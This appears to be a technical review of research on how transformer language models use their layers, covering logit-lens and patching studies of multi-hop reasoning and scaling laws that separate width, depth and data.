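Hu and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 models on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty, which were HellaSwag's everyday sentences, GSM8K's school maths, and AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American contest for strong high-school students. The table gives two of their cut-offs for the instruction-tuned models. The direction cut-off is the layer where contributions begin to point along the stream, and the distance cut-off is the layer where the logit lens gets halfway to the final prediction.

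| Parameters | Layers | Direction: HellaSwag | Direction: GSM8K | Direction: AIME24 | Distance: HellaSwag | Distance: GSM8K | Distance: AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 18 | 21 | 19 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 28 | 33 | 31 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 44 | 47 | 44 | 61 | 59 | 59 |

In all four models the direction cut-off comes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag. This difference probably has more to do with maths text than with difficulty, because the cut-off comes one to three layers earlier on AIME than on GSM8K, though AIME problems are far harder. The distance cut-off moves by at most two layers, in either direction. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models don't adapt their depth to the difficulty of the task.

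The direction cut-off could have moved a long way but didn't, whereas the logit lens cut-offs had much less room to move. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the logit lens's five most likely tokens first overlap enough with the final five at layer 27 of 28 on all three benchmarks, so a harder task could hardly push that cut-off later.

### Models trained to reason at length

A reasoning model might be expected to use its layers differently. DeepSeek trained versions of the Qwen 2.5 models on long chains of thought written by its own larger model, R1, a procedure called distillation. Hu and colleagues compared each distilled model with the model it started from. These are the cut-offs on AIME24, the benchmark where extra reasoning should matter most:

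| Parameters | Layers | Direction: original | Direction: distilled | Distance: original | Distance: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 17 | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 31 | 43 | 42 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 47 | 47 | 60 | 58 |

The distilled models reason better but use their layers almost exactly as before. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning over longer sequences rather than deeper computation for each token. A model that writes out its steps gets more serial computation by running more forward passes, so there is little need for training to lengthen the chain of computation within one pass.

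Pruning experiments support this. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* compares Llama 3.1 8B with a distilled version on GSM8K, both using chain of thought. Removing shallow or middle layers did the most damage in both models, reducing accuracy by 0.6 or more in the worst cases. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* also found that the critical layers for maths stayed the same after distillation and reinforcement learning. Removing these layers cut accuracy by up to 80%, while factual recall had no critical layers. So the kind of task affects which layers are critical, though further training doesn't change them.

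However, one study of longer tasks suggests that models use more of their layers as a task proceeds. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) applied the layer-skipping test to agents, which are models that work through a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results. In the first turn of a coding task, the middle and later layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had little influence on future tokens, as in the earlier work. By the fourth turn, roughly layers 10 to 45 had a strong influence. The pattern held on two other sets of tasks and in another company's model, Minimax-M2.

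But each turn's input contains all the earlier turns, so the text keeps getting longer. The test records the largest effect at any position, and the largest of ten thousand values tends to exceed the largest of one thousand even if the model treats every token the same way. Cui and Luo checked that the result didn't depend on the choice of tasks or on which model wrote the text, but neither check controls for length.

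With the cut-offs used by Hu and colleagues, the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen 3 differed by at most one layer on every measure and every kind of task. In GLM-4.5-Air, the direction cut-off was at 0.28 of the model's depth on research tasks and 0.74 on coding, although the two kinds of task are not known to differ in number of steps.

### Family stories with a known number of hops

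None of these benchmarks varies the number of steps while keeping everything else the same. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They used CLUTRR, a program that generates short stories about family relations. In a two-hop story such as "Rosa has a son called Tim. Tim has a brother named Karl. Therefore, Karl is Rosa's", the model has to continue with "son". The stories had 2 to 10 hops and no distracting details, with 100 test stories for each length. The answer was always one of 14 single-token words, such as "niece" or "grandfather", so the model had to produce it in a single pass, without written reasoning.

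They tested open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 117 million to 14 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They applied the logit lens to every layer at the last token of each story, and recorded the probability assigned to the 14 family words and whether the most likely token was the right answer.

In every model, the family words took a very high share of the probability from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. That share dipped again in the last few layers, where the prediction spread out over more tokens. The most striking case was Phi-4-Reasoning, a 40-layer model from Microsoft. On ten-hop stories its intermediate layers gave the right answer up to 50% of the time, but the final layer only 10%, often because it preferred a blank line for someone to fill in. (Curth and colleagues suspect that the model expected a chat format, which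 they didn't use.)

In most of the smaller models, the curves for stories of all lengths, easy and hard, began to rise at the same layer, and accuracy was poor throughout. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the curves for short stories began to rise several layers before those for long ones.

The number of layers can't explain which models adapt. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models have 28 layers, as many as the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, and the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters has 36. The larger models differ from the smaller ones in being wider and better at the task.

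Part of the apparent delay could also come from lower final accuracy on long stories. If a model ends up right on 80% of short stories and 20% of long ones, and both curves have covered a quarter of their rise by layer 20, accuracy at that layer is 20% on short stories and 5% on long ones. The curve for long stories seems to have barely started, though the timing is identical. The total probability of the family words also rose later for longer stories, which is somewhat better evidence of a real delay because it doesn't require a right answer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence in pretrained models limited.

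### Following one relation through the layers

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable. To find out when the model combines the relations behind it, Curth and colleagues used causal patching. They took a story, changed one relation word, say "brother" to "father", and recorded the streams for both versions. Then they ran the changed story again, but at one token and one layer they put back the stream from the original story, and let the remaining layers run. With D for the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, before the model turns scores into probabilities:

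```
recovery  =  ( D_patched − D_changed )  /  ( D_original − D_changed )     (0 if negative)
```

If D is 4 for the original story and −2 for the changed one, and patching brings it to 1, the recovery is 3/6 = 0.5.

Recovery at the changed word starts at 1, because restoring the word before the first layer restores the whole story. It falls once information from the word has reached other tokens, because patching the word no longer corrects what those tokens hold. Recovery at the last token rises instead, and reaches 1 when all the information about the relation has arrived there. Between the fall of the first curve and the rise of the second, the information is at other tokens or still moving between them. The number of layers in that gap roughly indicates how much of its depth the model uses to combine information across the text.

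Patching needs one run for every token and layer, so the experiment used only 30 stories per setting, and fewer where the model didn't change its answer when the relation changed. Most of these stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change.

In longer stories, recovery at the changed word fell at earlier layers, so the models began to mix the relations into other tokens sooner. On average, recovery at the last token also began to rise earlier. In a repeat of the test on stories with the full range of family relations, the models again mixed earlier, but recovery at the last token no longer began to rise earlier. The exception was GPT-2 Large, which did not mix earlier for long stories and instead finished later.

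Longer chains take up more layers in most of these models, mainly because the work starts in earlier layers. That is compatible with composition, which requires only that the steps come in order. But the pretrained models were not very consistent in the order they combined the relations, except that they tended to incorporate the last one last. Without a clear order, it is hard to say that each step used the result of the previous one.

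### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, replacing each name with a label such as "Person3" so that the models couldn't memorise the families. They trained one version of each model by updating all its weights and another with LoRA, which adds a small trainable adjustment to chosen weights, here only those of the attention blocks.

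Both versions learned to solve unseen stories of up to ten hops, but they got there differently:

- **With LoRA**, the answer became readable at about the same layer for every story length. In the patching test, the models used about the same range of layers as before, but mixed relations earlier and finished later for longer stories. They also solved stories of 11 to 15 hops without losing accuracy.
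- **With all weights updated**, the answer to longer stories became readable at later layers, most clearly in the larger models. These models spent far more of their depth combining relations, and took in the last relation first and the first relation last. On stories longer than those in training, they got worse.

The fully fine-tuned models are the best evidence in this literature that a transformer can use more layers for longer chains, but they lost their general language ability entirely. A perplexity of 15 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely options. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on ordinary text was 15.6 before training, 15.7 after LoRA and over 1,000 after full fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has to remain a general language model can't give up layers it needs for other work, such as joining word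 fragments in the early layers. They also suggest that the fully fine-tuned models already used all their layers on the chain lengths they were trained on and had none left for longer chains.

In both versions, patching also showed information about relations moving into later family words before the model had reached the question. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at those words can't depend on which two people the last sentence names. It apparently combines relations in advance, whether or not the question will require them.

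### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging over tokens. When Gupta and colleagues traced how models recall facts, the first token of an answer settled at a much later layer than the rest. If a harder question delayed only the first token by three layers, the average delay would be one layer for a three-token answer and 0.03 layers for a hundred-token answer. Curth and colleagues think this is one reason Hu and colleagues found no effect. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) looks at individual results and reports that answers to small subtractions appear as early as layers 25 to 30, and answers to large ones around layers 35 to 38.

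Ordinary text also contains many tokens that settle late for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applied the logit lens to six models and found that the share of tokens settling only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. When most tokens settle that late, a few harder ones can hardly change the average settling depth.

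The difficulty labels are also a weak measure of how many serial steps a forward pass needs. An AIME problem is hard mostly because it takes a long argument to solve, and if the text spells that argument out, each pass has to supply only the next small piece. The hard part is then choosing the right piece, which may take knowledge rather than more serial steps within the pass. The levels in MATH have the same weakness. The hop counts in MQuAKE are a better measure, but they cover only a narrow range.

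Even the family stories may need fewer serial steps than they have hops. A model could count +1 generation for each parent, -1 for each child and 0 for each sibling, and add all the counts in parallel. The total and the sex of the last person determine much of the answer. This might be how the LoRA models handled 15-hop stories at the same depth as two-hop stories, though the experiments don't test it.

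It also matters whether the model can solve the problem. A model that can't follow four hops in one pass does no four-hop computation, so its layers will look the same on four hops as on two. Csordás and colleagues drew their examples at random, and in the MQuAKE experiments described earlier, Llama 3 8B failed most three-hop and four-hop questions even when it knew every fact in them. In the family stories, the pretrained models that showed a difference in the logit lens were mostly the ones that could do the task reasonably well.

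The depth score rises only when importance shifts towards later layers, but Curth and colleagues found that longer chains mostly start earlier. In a 4-layer model with importances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the depth score is 2.5. If a longer problem raises layer 1's importance to 0.4, three layers contribute substantially instead of two, yet the score falls to 2.15. The score and the future-token test behind it also miss any step that the model completes at a single token.

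Curth and colleagues checked this by applying the older measures, contribution size and cosine similarity, to the same models and stories. In the pretrained models, late layers were weaker, as in earlier work, and results for short and long stories differed only slightly and inconsistently. In the fine-tuned models, cosine similarity was clearly lower for longer stories, which they interpret as more new computation. The older measures therefore detected the strong effect in the fine-tuned models but missed the weak one in the pretrained models.

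Sample size explains less of the disagreement. Twenty examples per level is few, but the patching results rest on only 30. Model size matters more, because the controlled stories were tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters and 48 layers, while the evidence on 80-layer models comes from the looser benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B may well use its upper layers for longer family chains, or start processing them earlier, and neither group's experiments would have shown it.

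## How much loss falls as layers are added

Researchers testing trained models have found little evidence that deeper ones follow longer chains of steps, but deeper models do score better. Csordás and colleagues took 132 base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that scores generally rose with the number of layers. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's score from its depth, its width (the length of the vectors in its residual stream) and the size of its feed-forward blocks. Depth was a statistically significant predictor with the other two held fixed (p < 0.0001), and it stayed significant when the regression allowed for differences between model families.

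Csordás and colleagues take their regression to mean that adding layers makes models better. But it shows only a correlation, and it can't separate the effect of depth from that of total parameter count. A standard transformer has about 12 × width² × layers parameters, so of two models with the same width and feed-forward size, the deeper one always has more. At a width of 4,096, each layer adds about 0.2 billion parameters, so a 32-layer model has about 6.4 billion and a 64-layer model about 12.9 billion. Csordás and colleagues left total parameter count out of the regression because it is highly correlated with the other predictors. We therefore can't tell whether adding as many parameters by widening the model would have helped as much.

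Models of different depths also differ in their training data. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and the quality of the text matters too. Emmy Liu, Bertsch and colleagues point out in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, an analysis of 92 open models, that smaller models with curated data or different design choices sometimes outperform larger ones trained on more tokens. The regression has no variable for the amount or quality of data, so some of the effect of data may show up as an effect of depth.

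### Separate terms for width, depth and data

Scaling laws usually predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and its number of training tokens, as if a parameter were equally useful wherever it went. Liu and colleagues split the effect of model size into one term for width and one for depth:

```
loss  =  A / width^a  +  B / layers^b  +  C / tokens^c  +  floor
```

The floor is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The width term covers errors that occur because the stream is too narrow to represent everything the model needs. The depth term covers errors in how the layers transform the stream, which would remain even if the stream had unlimited room. Liu and colleagues leave out terms that depend on both width and depth, arguing that these are small in large models. They based the formula on earlier theory and measurements and did not derive it from first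 principles.

The formula has seven unknown numbers, and most open model families include too few models to estimate them. Liu and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to find the best balance between model size and training data. They took loss values that a later replication attempt had reconstructed, and looked up each model's width and depth in DeepMind's paper. They dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, mostly from models early in training, and fitted the formula to the remaining 203.

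The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3 and the data exponent 0.30 ± 0.01. The formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average. Because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, Liu and colleagues also tried a version that counts two fewer layers, which gave a depth exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2.

The depth exponent is the least certain of the three. Its estimate is 1.2, and two standard errors either side give a range from 0.6 to 1.8. Doubling the number of layers cuts the depth term by about a third if the exponent is 0.6, and by about 70% if it is 1.8.

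The shapes of the Chinchilla models explain much of the uncertainty. Their depth grows roughly as width to the power 0.67, so a model twice as wide has about 1.6 times as many layers. If every model followed this rule exactly, a 1/layers term would be proportional to 1/width^0.67, and the fit would have to distinguish it from a 1/width term over a limited range of sizes. The separate effect of depth is visible only in models that depart from the rule.

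Two further checks support the formula less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues fitted it to a random four-fifths of the points and predicted the rest, and over ten such splits the error was again about 0.4%. But the data include models of the same size with different amounts of training, so most of the withheld points probably had the same model shape as points used in the fit. Liu and colleagues also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data. The depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but resampling should give values centred near the original estimate of 1.2, with a spread close to its standard error of 0.3. Something in the fitting procedure, such as its starting values, may have kept the exponent close to 1.

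Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are the same for all current language models, whatever the data, and that only the coefficients A, B and C vary. They fix the width and depth exponents at 1 and the data exponent at one third, and the formula fits the Chinchilla models well. For the Pythia models, the width and depth terms come from fitting three unknown numbers to only six models, and Liu and Gore call this evidence less conclusive. A good fit shows that the data are compatible with these exponents, but other exponents might fit about as well.

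### Where one over depth comes from

Averaging predicts an exponent of 1. Suppose the stream needs to change by 12 in some direction, and four layers estimate the change as 14, 9, 13 and 11. Each layer adds a quarter of its estimate, so the total change is 11.75, closer to 12 than any single estimate. If each estimate is typically off by 2, the average of four is typically off by 1 and the average of sixteen by 0.5.

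The loss above its minimum grows with the square of this error, so it is proportional to 1/layers. Going from four layers to sixteen cuts it to a quarter.

The argument holds only if the layers' errors are independent and centred on the right answer. If every layer overestimated by 1, their average would also be too high by 1, however many layers there were. Liu and colleagues give this as the worst case, in which the depth term does not fall at all.

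Under smooth refinement the error comes from taking straight steps along a curve. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its current size. After one unit of time it should reach 2.718. A network with four layers would cover the distance in four steps, each adding a quarter of the current value:

```
 4 steps:   1 → 1.250 → 1.563 → 1.953 → 2.441      short by 0.277
 8 steps:   reaches 2.566                          short by 0.152
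16 steps:   reaches 2.638                          short by 0.080
```

Each doubling of the steps nearly halves the error, so the squared error falls to a little more than a quarter of its previous value and the exponent approaches 2. The errors add up because every step in this example falls short. If the errors of different steps are unrelated, the exponent rises to 3, which Liu and colleagues expect to be the typical case. Until the layers have learned their steps well, the exponent stays near 1, as it does under averaging.

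### Small networks that imitate a known one

To distinguish averaging from smooth refinement, Liu and colleagues ran several versions of their experiment, in which small "student" networks imitate a 128-layer "teacher". All the networks had residual streams of 32 numbers, feed-forward blocks and no attention. Each student was as wide as the teacher, so any remaining error had to come from the student's depth or training.

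Besides the teacher with unrelated random weights in each layer, the researchers built one with the same weights in every layer, whose stream followed a smooth path. They also varied how peaked the teacher's output was. A peaked output puts almost all the probability on a few of the 128 options, while a flat one spreads it over many. The table gives the fitted depth exponents after 40,000 training steps.

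| Teacher | Peaked output | Flatter output |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights in every layer (smooth path) | about 1 | about 3 |
| Different random weights in each layer | about 1 | about 1 |

For the smooth teacher with flatter output, the exponent was near 1 early in training and approached 3 later, as the theory predicts. When the teacher's output was peaked, the students' loss was still falling at the end of training. Doubling the number of training steps raised the exponent somewhat, but the students of the most peaked teachers never finished learning within the computing budget.

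Liu and colleagues ran a sharper test by changing the students' layers. Each layer took a trial half-step, computed the direction there, and used that direction for the full step. This is a standard way to follow a curve more accurately, and it should raise the exponent to about 5 if the students are following a smooth path. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher, though some of the deeper students may not have finished training. It stayed near 1 with the random teacher, which gives the students no path to follow.

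Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably average, because their depth exponent is near 1 and a fully trained model on a smooth path would have an exponent near 3. The measured exponent, 1.2 ± 0.3, is six standard errors below 3, so it is fairly safe to rule out a fully learned smooth path. But language also tends to have peaked next-token probabilities, which Liu and Gore's account of training speed relies on, and students of the smooth teacher also got an exponent of 1 when the probabilities were peaked. The exponent alone therefore doesn't rule out a smooth path that the model has only partly learned.

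The other evidence for averaging was that neighbouring layers' contributions in language models point in largely unrelated directions. The students weaken this evidence a little, because even those with a smooth teacher had angles between neighbouring contributions that were far from zero, though smaller than the other students' angles. Averaging is still the better of the two explanations, but by less than the loss curve first suggests. The experiment also compares only the two forms of spreading, as neither teacher was designed to require composition.

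### What doubling the layers buys

If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, doubling the layers at a fixed width halves the depth term and leaves the other terms unchanged. How much the loss falls depends on how large the depth term is, and Liu and Gore calculate this for a model of the best shape.

The parameter count is proportional to width² × layers, so making a model 1% deeper adds 1% to the count, while making it 1% wider adds 2%. In the best shape, adding a parameter through width reduces the loss as much as adding one through depth, so 1% more width must reduce the loss twice as much as 1% more layers. Each term shrinks by 1% when its own dimension grows by 1%, so the width term must be twice the depth term.

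A similar argument applies to data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. At the best shape, the sum of the width and depth terms falls as the inverse cube root of the number of parameters, and the data term falls as the inverse cube root of the number of tokens. A given amount of compute yields the lowest loss when that sum equals the data term. The reducible loss (everything above the floor) then splits 3:2:1 between data, width and depth, so the depth term is a sixth of it.

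The table applies these proportions to a model with a reducible loss of 6 units, keeping the training data fixed.

| Change | Parameters | Data term | Width term | Depth term | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | |
| Twice the layers | ×2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8% |
| Width and layers both ×1.26 | ×2 | 3 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 5.38 | 10% |
| Eight times the layers | ×8 | 3 | 2 | 0.125 | 5.125 | 15% |
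| Twice the width and twice the layers | ×8 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 25% |

Doubling the layers roughly doubles the compute and removes about 8% of the reducible loss. The first doubling helps most, since going from 20 layers to 40 halves the depth term and halving it again takes another 40 layers. Adding layers alone cannot remove the width term, so multiplying the layers by eight lowers the loss much less than doubling both depth and width.

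These returns are small but above zero at every depth. Under averaging, an 81st layer would still reduce the loss slightly even if it did the same job as the 80th. Deeper models can therefore score better on benchmarks even if the extra layers compute nothing new.

### The best ratio of width to depth

The rule that the width term should be twice the depth term fixes the ratio of width to layers:

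```
width / layers  =  A / (2B)
```

The best ratio of width to depth doesn't depend on the size of the model, so a model with eight times the parameters should be twice as wide and twice as deep. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla models, the best ratio is about 64, so a 32-layer model should have a width of about 2,000 and an 80-layer model a width of about 5,100.

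Liu and Gore estimate that departing from this ratio raises the loss by less than 5% of the reducible loss, as long as the ratio stays between about 20 and 180. With the 3 : 2 : 1 split, the increase is nearer 7% at the two ends of this range. For a fixed number of parameters, a model at one end has more than four times as many layers as a model at the other.

Because loss changes little near the best shape, a model's layer count is hard to interpret. The Chinchilla, Pythia and GPT-3 models all lie near the predicted ratio, and in the more recent Farseer models width is exactly proportional to depth. Liu and Gore suggest that this is because developers probably tried various shapes. Width is also proportional to depth in the three largest GPT-3 models, but in the Chinchilla models it grows faster than depth. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the GPT-3 or Chinchilla developers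 searched for the best shape. They suggest that small models may depart from the rule because some of their parameters, such as those in the output layer, grow in proportion to width rather than its square.

Because the optimum is flat, developers can also choose a model's depth for reasons other than loss. A developer who believes that more layers help with reasoning can add many of them and make the model narrower, with little effect on the loss.

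The ratio itself is also harder to estimate if developers mostly build models near the optimum, because the losses of those models hardly vary with shape and so give little information about how much depth and width each reduce loss. The Farseer models are an extreme case, since their width is always the same multiple of their depth. Liu and Gore can't separate the two terms with Farseer data at all, and the good fit they report there tests only the combined effect of model size.

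### Studies that reach a different balance

Other theories predict that depth and width should grow at different rates. Liu and colleagues cite Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), whose analysis of attention implies that the depth term falls exponentially. In that case, the number of layers should grow only with the logarithm of the width, so nearly all the extra parameters of a large model should go into width. If doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 calls for five more layers, doubling it again to 4,000 calls for about five more. Liu and colleagues object that loss would then not follow a clean power law in the number of parameters, whereas it does near the best shapes.

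*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a much simpler task, inferring a linear relationship from examples in the input. The loss also has separate power-law terms for width and depth, but their exponents depend on the data. The best number of layers grows as width to the power ν, where ν measures how quickly the variation in the data falls off from its largest direction to its smaller ones. If ν is 1, the best depth grows in proportion to width. If it is 1.5, doubling the width multiplies the best depth by about 2.8. This conflicts with Liu and Gore's claim that the exponents are universal, although a theory of linear regression may not carry over to language.

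Two groups trained models of many shapes. One found that depth should grow faster than width as models get larger, and the other found that it should grow more slowly. The table applies each group's fitted rule to an eightfold increase in parameters.

| | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, if both exponents are 1 | ×2.0 | ×2.0 |
| Shapes of the actual Chinchilla models | ×1.7 | ×2.2 |
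| Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* | ×2.6 | ×1.8 |
| Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion* | ×1.4 | ×2.4 |

Sun and colleagues trained 152 model shapes across twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best number of layers rose from 6 at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. If loss has separate power-law terms for width and depth, this trend implies a depth exponent about 0.6 times the width exponent. Weaker returns to depth call for more layers because the depth term shrinks more slowly, so it takes more layers to keep pace with the width term. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have measured the two terms separately.

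Sun and colleagues' models are tiny, and they predict single bytes of text, with a vocabulary of 256. At 50 million parameters and 40 layers, the usual parameter formula gives a width of about 320. That is a width-to-depth ratio of 8, far below the 64 that Liu and Gore found best. The study is good evidence that the best shape depends on the kind of model, but weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. Sun and colleagues say that they didn't tune the training for each depth and do not offer a rule for large-scale training.

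Fahim and Karim claim that beyond a critical depth, extra layers make a model worse. They trained models of 30 shapes, with up to about 7 billion parameters. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. At around 7 billion parameters, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 reached a loss of 2.298, while one with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 reached 2.417.

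The comparison at a width of 512 is better evidence about training than about depth. A 24-layer model could copy a 16-layer one if its last eight layers added nothing to the stream, so if its loss is higher, training failed to find a solution that was available. Fahim and Karim used a single random seed and the same peak learning rate for every shape, and a rate that suits 16 layers may not suit 24. CompleteP is a method that adapts a model's setup and optimiser to its depth. Sun and colleagues mention research on it showing that such choices can change how efficiently deep models train. The differences at this width are also small, and the 32-layer model did better than the 24-layer one.

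The gap at 7 billion parameters is larger and harder to dismiss. If the two models had the same number of parameters, Liu and Gore's formula would predict similar losses, with the deeper model's slightly lower. But the same doubt about the learning rate applies, and the paper reports the models' sizes inconsistently, giving the 64-layer one 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another.

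Extrapolating from these results, Fahim and Karim estimate that GPT-3 (96 layers), Llama 3 70B (80) and PaLM (118) are 3.6 to 4.9 times deeper than they should be. The same three models have width-to-depth ratios of 128, 102 and 156, which by Liu and Gore's formula are all within the flat range and, if anything, on the shallow side. Fahim and Karim attribute such layer counts to developers' intuition that deeper networks are better at compositional reasoning. A developer who only wanted a low loss could have chosen the same counts, so they don't confirm that motive.

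Differences in method could account for much of the disagreement. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released the Gemstones, a set of over 4,000 checkpoints from transformers of various shapes with up to 2 billion parameters. They found that scaling-law recommendations can be highly sensitive to experimental design and to which checkpoints are included in the fit. A rule for the best depth therefore needs to come with the training recipe used to derive it.

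### What an average loss can hide

The loss in all these studies is an average over every token of ordinary text, and few of those tokens require a chain of dependent steps. If one token in a thousand does, and a deeper model cuts the loss on that token by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. The typical error of Liu and colleagues' fit is five times larger, 0.01 at a total loss of about 2.5, so a real gain in composition could easily go unnoticed in the curve.

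Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared models with the same number of parameters but different shapes on language modelling and on compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Csordás and colleagues cite the work as showing that more depth does not help with compositional generalisation. Sun and colleagues instead cite it as showing diminishing returns to depth, which would still allow the first few extra layers to help.

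Composition could also produce the 1/layers law. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in some difficult group need more than 10 layers, a twentieth need more than 20, and a fortieth need more than 40. If a model fails on every token that needs more layers than it has, its loss on the group halves with each doubling of depth, without any averaging. Liu and Gore describe a similar mainstream explanation of scaling laws, in which the frequency or importance of skills follows a power law, models learn the more frequent or important skills first, and the loss therefore follows a power law too.

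Nobody has shown that chain lengths in text follow such a distribution, and the middle layers make smaller turns in deeper models, which fits averaging better. But Liu and colleagues accept that they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

They also checked whether deeper models add new stages. They compared the two groups of layers behind the Space Needle answer in the 36-layer Pythia model with published results from the same kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 48, 28 and 44 layers. Each group covered roughly the same share of the layers in every model, so deeper models had larger groups but no extra ones. This supports averaging within groups, but prompts that ask for a single fact may need only two stages at any depth. Testing whether a deeper model adds a third or fourth stage would require prompts that need longer chains of steps.

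## Why later layers may end up doing little new work

A transformer's design allows layer 60 to build on layer 50. If late layers rarely build on each other, something in how developers build or train these models must make this unlikely. Researchers have proposed three causes: the residual stream grows as layers add to it, the training objective includes predicting a lot of unpredictable text, and the usual training schedule starts every layer from random weights at the same time. Testing any of these means changing it and training new models, so most of the experiments are small.

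### The stream gets longer

In a Pre-LN model, each block normalises the stream it reads, but nothing shortens the stream itself. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, work out how fast it grows if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared lengths, plus a term for each pair that measures how far the two point the same way. For independent random vectors, the pair terms average zero. If the starting vector also has length 1, layer l reads the sum of l such vectors:

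```
expected ‖ h(0) + c(1) + … + c(l−1) ‖²  =  1 + 1 + … + 1  =  l

length of the stream that layer l reads  ≈  √l
```

Layer 10 therefore reads a stream of length 3.2, and layer 80 reads one of length 8.9. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns it by about 18 degrees at layer 10 and 6 at layer 80.

Contributions that point along the stream make it grow faster. If they all pointed the same way, the stream would have length 80 at layer 80. In the second half of the Llama models, contributions point partly along the stream, so the stream there should grow somewhat faster than √l.

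The growth also makes late layers less sensitive to each other. Normalisation divides by the stream's length, so a vector of length 1 from an earlier layer is 32% as long as layer 10's normalised input but only 11% as long as layer 80's. Skipping a layer would then disturb late layers less than early ones, even if all the layers were equally good at using the others' outputs.

A model could compensate for this by writing longer vectors in its later layers, which requires larger weights. Csordás and colleagues point out that most models train with weight decay, which discourages large weights by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream grows rapidly, while the outputs of the blocks seem to grow more slowly.

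Weight decay may not fully prevent deeper layers from producing larger outputs, because the normalisation in each block has a gain, a learned factor that multiplies the normalised input. Franke and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found that the residual stream vectors entering its deeper layers were longer. They think the gain, not the weights, probably produces the larger outputs needed to match this growth.

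Smooth growth also doesn't explain why the Llama models' contributions drop sharply near the middle, or why Qwen 3 32B, which uses the same normalisation, has no such drop. Finding out how much the growth matters requires changing it and seeing what happens to the late layers.

### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that Pre-LN is the root cause of weak late layers. Their argument concerns a block's derivative, which is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. For a Pre-LN block, it has two parts:

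```
derivative  =  identity  +  response of the block to its normalised input / size of the stream
```

The derivative of a block's output with respect to its input includes the identity because the stream passes through unchanged. When the stream is large, the rest of the derivative becomes small, and a change in the input passes through almost as if the block were missing. Sun and colleagues plotted these derivatives for Llama 2 7B, and they look more and more like the identity in deeper layers.

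Under the paper's own formula, the variance of the stream (roughly, the average square of its entries) grows more slowly with depth than the exponential rate claimed in the abstract. With the formula's constants set to 1, each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the square root of the current variance, so the factor shrinks as the stream grows. Starting from 1, the variance is 2 at layer 2, 3.4 at layer 3 and about 1,600 at layer 80, which is roughly quadratic growth. If the factor stayed at its initial value of 2, growth would be exponential and the variance would be about 6 × 10²³ at layer 80. Late layers would then have to write vectors whose length is proportional to that of the stream, so their contributions would not be relatively small. The formal result establishes only that growth lies between linear and exponential. Late layers would still be at a disadvantage under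 quadratic or even linear growth.

The best evidence for the argument comes from two models with 130 million parameters that differ only in where they normalise. One uses Pre-LN and the other uses Post-LN, an older design that adds a block's output to the stream and then normalises the sum, so the stream can't keep growing. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first made little difference. In the Post-LN model, removing an early layer made little difference, but the later layers were critical.

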